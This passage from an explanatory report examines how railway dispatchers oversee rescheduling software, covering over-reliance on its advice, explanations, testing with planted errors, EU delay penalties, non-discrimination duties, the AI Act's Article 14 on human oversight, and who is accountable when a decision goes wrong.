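If the workload effect also applies to dispatchers, they would be least able to catch a bad recommendation when they are busiest. That would be a problem for tools such as ADA-PMB, whose recommendations Zieger and Richta describe as particularly helpful in stressful situations with many conflicts. The earlier test of when a review is worth the wait assumed that a busy dispatcher catches half as many errors as a calm one. The student results suggest that a large drop is possible, but they don't show how large it would be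 in a control room.

The 12-second delay probably matters less on a railway, where a dispatcher may have almost three minutes to decide between S and F. But other differences make errors harder to catch there. The students' automation missed one conflict in five, which gave them good reason to keep checking. If rescheduling software made one serious error in 500 decisions, a dispatcher might stop expecting any. A missed conflict is also easier to recognise than a poor solution. Two aircraft heading for each other are visible on the map, but a plan that holds S for a train that will arrive late looks like any other plan.

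### Do explanations improve judgement?

A common suggestion is that the software should explain its advice. In railway research, this idea goes back at least to 1996, when Fay, Schnieder and Janhsen wanted a system to give dispatchers reasons along with its proposals (*Application Of Expert Knowledge For Train Dispatching Decision Support*).

An explanation improves dispatchers' judgement if it leads them to accept more good advice and less bad advice. If they accept more of both, the explanation has only made the advice more persuasive. The table shows the difference with invented figures for 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad.

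| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Persuasive explanation | 81 | 8 | 89 |
| Informative explanation | 81 | 3 | 84 |

A railway that measured only how often dispatchers accept the system's advice would choose the persuasive explanation, even though dispatchers would then approve more bad advice than with no explanation.

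MAHALO, a European research project on air traffic, compared explaining advice with making it resemble the controller's own solutions. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyse data from 32 of them. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, then received advice on similar conflicts four to six weeks later.

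The advice matched the controller's own habits or the group's, or came from an optimisation that ignored both. It appeared in three forms: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of headings to avoid, or the line and diagram with a written explanation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. They could accept or change the advice, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

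In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice based on their own habits, but in one Swedish scenario they agreed more with the personal advice. The personal advice matched their habits only roughly at best, because most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The optimised advice also differed between the countries: it was designed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

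The level of explanation had no significant overall effect, but the data pointed towards less agreement when the display showed more detail. With more detail, controllers who preferred a gap close to the optimised one generally agreed as much or more. Those who preferred a different gap tended to agree less and change the advice more, apparently because the explanation helped them see that the advice differed from what they would have done.

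That is useful, but a gap that differs from a controller's preference is not necessarily an error. The experiment's seven measures covered acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time and changes to the gap, and none recorded whether controllers caught bad advice. In CORDIS's summary of the project, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the idea that explanation should lower acceptance of poor advice is a thought experiment. MAHALO therefore shows that explanation does not simply raise acceptance, but it does not show that explanation improves judgement.

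Advice that resembles the user's own solutions can also repeat the user's mistakes. Suppose a dispatcher makes a poor choice in 20 per cent of conflicts. If the software copies the dispatcher perfectly, it makes the same poor choices, and the dispatcher will probably approve them. If the software instead errs independently in 20 per cent of conflicts, both are wrong in only 4 per cent, and in most other bad cases their disagreement gives the dispatcher a reason to look again. According to the summary in CORDIS, advice can also steer people towards one way of solving a problem. MAHALO's advice always turned one aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly.

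Research in other fields gives little reason to expect that explanations alone will help dispatchers notice the system's errors. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. A dispatcher with two minutes to act is unlikely to read explanations more carefully. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites work on disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

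For S and F, the most useful explanation may be very short, such as "F first, if F arrives before 10:04:45; forecast 10:03". The dispatcher can compare these times with other information. A dispatcher who has just heard that a door fault will delay F by two minutes can see at once that the advice no longer holds. The explanation "F has higher priority" would justify the advice without helping anyone check it. No trial has shown that the conditional wording works, but it directs attention to the kind of error that a dispatcher is well placed to catch.

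Comparing options can show the dispatcher a trade-off the software has weighted badly, such as one between train delay and passenger delay, but it does not reveal a missing fact. If the software calculates every option from the same wrong arrival time, they will all be wrong in the same way, however many it lists.

### How little evidence comes from railways

Most of these findings come from air traffic, from students or from people working online. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, reviewed research on AI advice in control rooms of all kinds. They found 81 studies, 43 of them published since 2015. Of these, 25 dealt in any depth with situation awareness, trust or explanation, and only two were about railways. One covered all three subjects, and the other only trust.

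The count leaves out some relevant work, such as the study of trust in ARS, because the review searched for studies of AI and decision support in control rooms. But the review also found weaknesses that a wider search would not remove. Only 11 of the 25 studies involved users in assessing the system, and Mancuso and colleagues conclude that researchers often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously.

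In one railway experiment that bears directly on situation awareness, Charles (2014) compared three kinds of tool for re-planning trains in a station area. The participants had no knowledge of signalling, so that experience would not influence the results. Those who used an electronic tool with automation managed the station more efficiently than those who used a list, but the list users understood the task better overall.

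Bainbridge's argument predicts this trade-off, and it appeared in people with no skills to lose. A dispatcher who learned the job with such a tool might perform well every day but understand the station less well than a colleague who learned without it. But the experiment involved novices in a laboratory. Experienced dispatchers already understand the station, and an automated tool may not weaken that understanding.

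### Practice, first choices and uncertainty

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On a railway, half an hour of manual work at a quiet time would be easy to arrange and would give dispatchers practice in basic re-planning. Performance would drop during that time, since signallers in the London simulator scored lower when working manually than with ARS. Dispatchers would also need a simulator to prepare for a blocked line, because manual work in a quiet period would not prepare them for one. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

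She bases her case for practice on how memory and skill work, not on a trial of practice sessions. A railway could run such a trial by giving some dispatchers regular manual sessions and comparing how many errors they and their colleagues caught a year later.

Another remedy is to ask dispatchers for their own choice before they see the advice. Research cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* found that this can reduce over-reliance, because people have to think about the problem first. But it takes time: if each choice takes 30 seconds and there are 20 conflicts an hour, the dispatcher spends ten minutes of every hour on this step.

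Asking dispatchers for their own choice before showing them the recommendation, in one conflict out of ten, would take only a minute an hour and would also produce useful data. According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, most controlled studies record only whether people accept advice after seeing it, which does not show how they reach the decision. The 70 per cent figure from Frankfurt has a similar weakness. If a dispatcher switched from S to F after seeing the recommendation, the railway would know that the advice had changed the decision. Comparing the outcomes of these switches with those of the original choices would show whether the advice had helped.

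The software can also show how certain it is, but evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who saw how confident the AI was relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. However, the studies cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* found that showing confidence as a number does not reliably improve people's judgement and can increase over-reliance.

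*MATRIX final report*, from a Swedish railway project, describes a machine-learning program that suggests which of two trains should go first and gives its confidence in the suggestion. The dispatcher remains responsible for the decision. A dispatcher who saw a confidence of 90 per cent would not know what could make the suggestion wrong. If nobody has entered F's door fault, the program may recommend the wrong order with high confidence. A range of arrival times for F would be easier to compare with what the driver says.

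To find out which display works best, a railway would have to knowingly give dispatchers some wrong advice. Doing this in live operation would cause delay, and Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that had been deliberately made to fail. A simulator avoids the delay, and the railway can tell dispatchers beforehand that some advice will be wrong, although this may make them more alert than they would be at work.

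*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) provides a model for such a test. Pilots chose where to land, and in one scenario the support system did not account for heavy traffic at Hanover. The researchers recorded whether pilots considered the traffic before choosing Hanover, and compared three versions of the AI support with a baseline. In a railway version, a driver could phone to report that F will not arrive until 10:10, while the software still forecasts 10:03 and recommends holding S. The researchers would record whether the dispatcher used the driver's report.

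Testing one dispatcher on a handful of errors would not be enough to estimate the share of errors dispatchers catch. If dispatchers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way would take nearly 100 planted errors for each display, or ten shown to each of ten dispatchers, and somewhat more if some dispatchers are much better at catching errors than others. The planted errors would have to be a small minority of the recommendations, because dispatchers who find a mistake in every second one will soon check them all.

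## Who is responsible for the decision

If a dispatcher approves a bad recommendation or lets a countdown expire, someone may later have to justify the result. A safety investigation would be the most serious case but probably the rarest, because the interlocking rejects unsafe routes whoever requests them. Disputes about money and fair treatment are more likely, because holding one company's train for another's always delays somebody.

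Tahamtan notes that dispatchers' decisions can greatly affect other companies, so dispatchers consult the companies involved. Software that acts within seconds leaves no time for this, so the companies would have to be consulted about its rules beforehand.

### What a decision costs

Many European railways have performance schemes, in which the party that causes a delay pays for it. The EU's railway directive lists wrongly applying priority rules among the causes of delay for which the infrastructure manager is responsible.

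Suppose trains S and F belong to different companies, F's company caused its three-minute delay, and the scheme charges €10 for each minute of delay passed on to another company. If F goes first, S is five minutes late and F's company owes €50. If S goes first, F loses another four minutes but its company owes nothing. F's company might object to F going first, even though this helps its own passengers. If the railway's rules give S priority but F is sent first anyway, the company could argue that the infrastructure manager should pay the €50.

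Larger changes will carry a separate penalty from the timetable that starts on 14 December 2030. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1184* (2026), which governs the use of track capacity, will require an infrastructure manager or train company that significantly changes an agreed train path to pay the other side. The basic rate is €1 to €8 per kilometre, multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 2. Cancelling a 200 km run could cost from €20 to €3,200, unless the cause was force majeure. A five-minute hold is unlikely to count as significant, although the European network of infrastructure managers has yet to set the criteria.

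### Treating train companies equally

European infrastructure managers already have a duty not to discriminate. *Impartiality of the infrastructure manager in respect of traffic management*, an article added to the railway directive in 2016, requires transparent and non-discriminatory traffic management by people with no conflict of interest. According to the Council of the European Union, one aim of the 2016 changes was to set clear rules for infrastructure managers that belong to the same group as a train company. DB InfraGO, for example, belongs to Deutsche Bahn, which also runs trains that compete with other companies' trains for the same tracks.

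The European Union's capacity regulation keeps this duty and makes it more specific, again from the December 2030 timetable. Infrastructure managers will have to publish their rules for dealing with late trains, which must aim to minimise the overall impact on all types of rail traffic. The rules may be priorities, such as fast trains before slow ones, or criteria and targets for an optimisation program, such as minimising delay minutes or the time to return to normal. A company that thinks it has been treated unfairly can appeal to the national rail regulator, which can also investigate on its own initiative.

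An optimisation program is therefore acceptable in principle, but its objective has to be public and defensible. Minimising passenger-minutes of delay alone would be hard to defend. A freight train carries no passengers, so the program would give its delay no weight and could hold it indefinitely. The program would also repeatedly give an established company's full trains priority over a new company's half-empty ones, even though it weighted every passenger equally.

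Regulators must also be able to check the data behind the weights. If the weights are passenger numbers, F goes first when it carries more than 1.25 times as many people as S. F carries 600, so S's company could reverse the decision by reporting 500 passengers instead of 200, and a regulator who saw only the formula would find nothing wrong.

Zieger and Richta argue that optimisation makes it easier to prove compliance, because the solver can show how close its plan is to the best possible. This is useful evidence that the program followed its stated objective, but weaker evidence that it treated companies equally, since ADA-PMB accepts any plan provably within 10 per cent of the best. Two plans might each cause 100 minutes of weighted delay, but one company might bear 70 of them under the first and 30 under the second. ADA-PMB could accept either, and a program that regularly found the first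 would disadvantage that company.

The regulator could detect such a bias from a long record of decisions, but hardly from a single one. Suppose two companies' trains meet in 1,000 conflicts in which the published criteria favour neither, and one company's train goes first in 560. If each order were equally likely and the conflicts were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 5,000. The regulator would then have good reason to ask for an explanation.

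To determine who was responsible for a decision, the railway would need the data the program had at the time, the software version, the weights, the plan it produced and what the dispatcher did. It would also need the dispatcher's reason for any change, which could be as short as "driver reports door fault". Some of this information is commercially confidential, so a competitor might see only an anonymised version.

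Zieger and Richta object that people can hardly explain the choices machine learning makes, and under these rules that is a serious objection. A railway can publish the reward it used to train a program, but that does not prove that the program maximises the reward in every case. However, a dispatcher's choices can also be hard to explain weeks later, whereas a railway can rerun a stored program with the original data. It could change only the companies' names and see whether the decision changed. This test would catch direct favouritism, but not a bias that acts through train type or route.

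### Is rescheduling software high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU AI Act's main duties cover systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the main duties.

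The Act can cover optimisation programs as well as machine learning. The amended version lists AI systems "based on search and optimisation" among the technologies for assessment bodies. The Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, so it probably does not cover a tool like STEG, which carries out a dispatcher's plan.

The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure, as quoted in Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heat or electricity. It does not mention railways, and a railway control system does not obviously qualify as "critical digital infrastructure", which refers to facilities such as data centres and internet exchanges.

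The legal text names road traffic specifically, so the narrower reading, which excludes railways, is much stronger. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the European transport technology organisation ERTICO, gives "traffic management infrastructure" as an example of an Annex III system. Taken literally, this could include railways, but the phrase may be shorthand for road traffic.

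Annex I of the EU AI Act lists one railway law, Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system, in Section B. Most of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, does not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain railway rules for AI safety components. The articles that create this obligation have applied since 27 July 2026, but they set no deadline for new railway rules.

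Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The case against including rescheduling software is that it exists to reduce delay, and the interlocking still keeps trains apart if the software chooses a bad order. The supplier also specifies the software's purpose, so it can state that the software has no safety purpose.

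That statement leaves open what happens if the software fails. A wrong AI forecast could mislead staff during degraded working, as the train-number display did at Altheim. A rule against using the forecast for safety checks might not prevent this, since the signaller at Altheim was not supposed to rely on the number display that way either.

A program that only chooses the order of trains is therefore probably not high-risk. The case is less clear for a larger system whose displays staff may consult when the safety equipment fails. Even if such a system were high-risk under Annex I, Article 14 would affect it only through future railway rules.

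### What Article 14 would require

If the broader reading of Annex III prevailed, Article 14 would apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then would generally be exempt until their design changed significantly, although those intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030. DB InfraGO plans to finish building ADA-PMB into its control system by the end of 2027, so the completion date could affect whether or when Article 14 applies to ADA-PMB. The later date for Annex I systems, 2 August 2028, would not make Article 14 apply to railways, because of the exception for Section B.

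Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

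Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. Its rule that two people must confirm a result applies only to certain biometric identification systems. ÖBB's countdown could therefore be compatible with the article if dispatchers had time to use the veto. Automatic route setting would be harder to reconcile with the article, because signallers cannot see which route comes next.

Railways could test a system against these requirements without waiting for the remaining rules. The 2026 amendments let member states permit real-world trials of high-risk AI in Section B products under a plan agreed with the national authority.

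### Seven principles from the rail industry

Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board has developed guidance that doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2025), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence*, a paper for the International Railway Safety Council, set out seven principles:

1. User empowerment: AI should complement people's strengths and compensate for their limitations.
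2. Ongoing capability development: staff should stay competent as AI changes, without becoming passive or dependent on it.
3. Collaborative human-AI teamwork: people and AI should work as partners.
4. Transparency and explainability: users should understand the AI well enough to step in when necessary.
5. Calibrated trust: users should rely on AI neither too much nor too little.
6. Ethical awareness: AI should respect social and cultural norms.
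7. Proactive organisational readiness: the organisation and its staff should prepare before introducing AI.

The board reviewed 187 papers, focusing on cars, healthcare and aviation because AI is more established in those fields than on British railways. It then drafted the principles and refined them through interviews with experts in AI, rail and human factors from Britain and elsewhere in Europe.

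Task allocation is part of the principle of user empowerment. For S and F, the software could calculate the effects on all the trains behind them, and the dispatcher could add what the driver had said about the door fault. The principle supports dividing the work this way but does not settle who should make the final choice, so supporters of ADA-PMB and supporters of ÖBB's countdown could both claim to follow it.

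Leach and colleagues call the principles an initial contribution and expect to refine them through practical use. The principles are well supported by research from other industries, but a railway trial would be needed to test whether following them leads to better decisions. None of the seven headings covers who is responsible for a decision that goes wrong.

### Must a person approve every decision?

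According to the argument from accountability, a person must approve each decision so that someone can always answer for it. The people and companies that a decision affects are entitled to an explanation. Somebody must also be able to correct a mistake and face the consequences, and software cannot be disciplined or pay compensation.

Some person or organisation must answer for each rescheduling decision, but it does not follow that someone must approve each one as it happens. The European Union's capacity regulation makes infrastructure managers responsible for traffic management, whichever employee or program chose the order of trains. A company whose train was held unfairly in Germany can complain about DB InfraGO, the infrastructure manager, without finding out who was on duty.

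Individual approval can still be valuable. A dispatcher who expects to explain a decision may examine it more carefully, and only someone on duty can use information that arrived a minute ago. But for either benefit, the dispatcher must have time to check the decision and be truly able to refuse it.

If a full check takes 63 seconds, as in the earlier illustration, a dispatcher who did nothing else could complete 57 an hour. If the software made 120 recommendations in that hour and the dispatcher had to approve them all, most would get less than a full check. The log would still show 120 human decisions. If one went badly wrong, the dispatcher could be blamed for an error they had no realistic chance of catching.

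Fear of blame can also discourage dispatchers from refusing advice. A dispatcher who accepts bad advice can say that the system recommended it, while one who refuses good advice has to defend the choice alone. So a dispatcher who suspects that F will be late may still find it safer to accept. DB InfraGO plans a second approval by the signaller, which could catch some of these errors, but the dispatcher and signaller might each assume that the other had checked.

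Supporters of letting the software act reply that whoever sets its policy and weights can be responsible for its decisions. Unlike a dispatcher, the person who changes a weight has time to consult the train companies and test the effects first. A regulator can also examine the change.

This reply works well for routine conflicts, in which the policy largely determines the result. It works less well when a decision depends on something that happened that morning, such as F's door fault. Responsibility should therefore depend on who could have prevented the particular mistake, as in these invented cases:

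| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The weights contradicted the published rules | The infrastructure manager's staff who set and approved them |
| The software did not follow its own weights | The supplier, and the infrastructure manager that accepted the software |
| F's company knew about the door fault but did not report it | F's company |
| The dispatcher knew about the fault and had time to act, but let S wait | The dispatcher |
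| The dispatcher knew about the fault but had too many other conflicts to deal with | The infrastructure manager, which set the staffing and the size of the area |

The last two cases could look identical in a log that recorded only the dispatcher's approval. To tell them apart, the railway would also have to record when the driver reported the fault, how long the dispatcher had to respond and how many other conflicts were open at the time.
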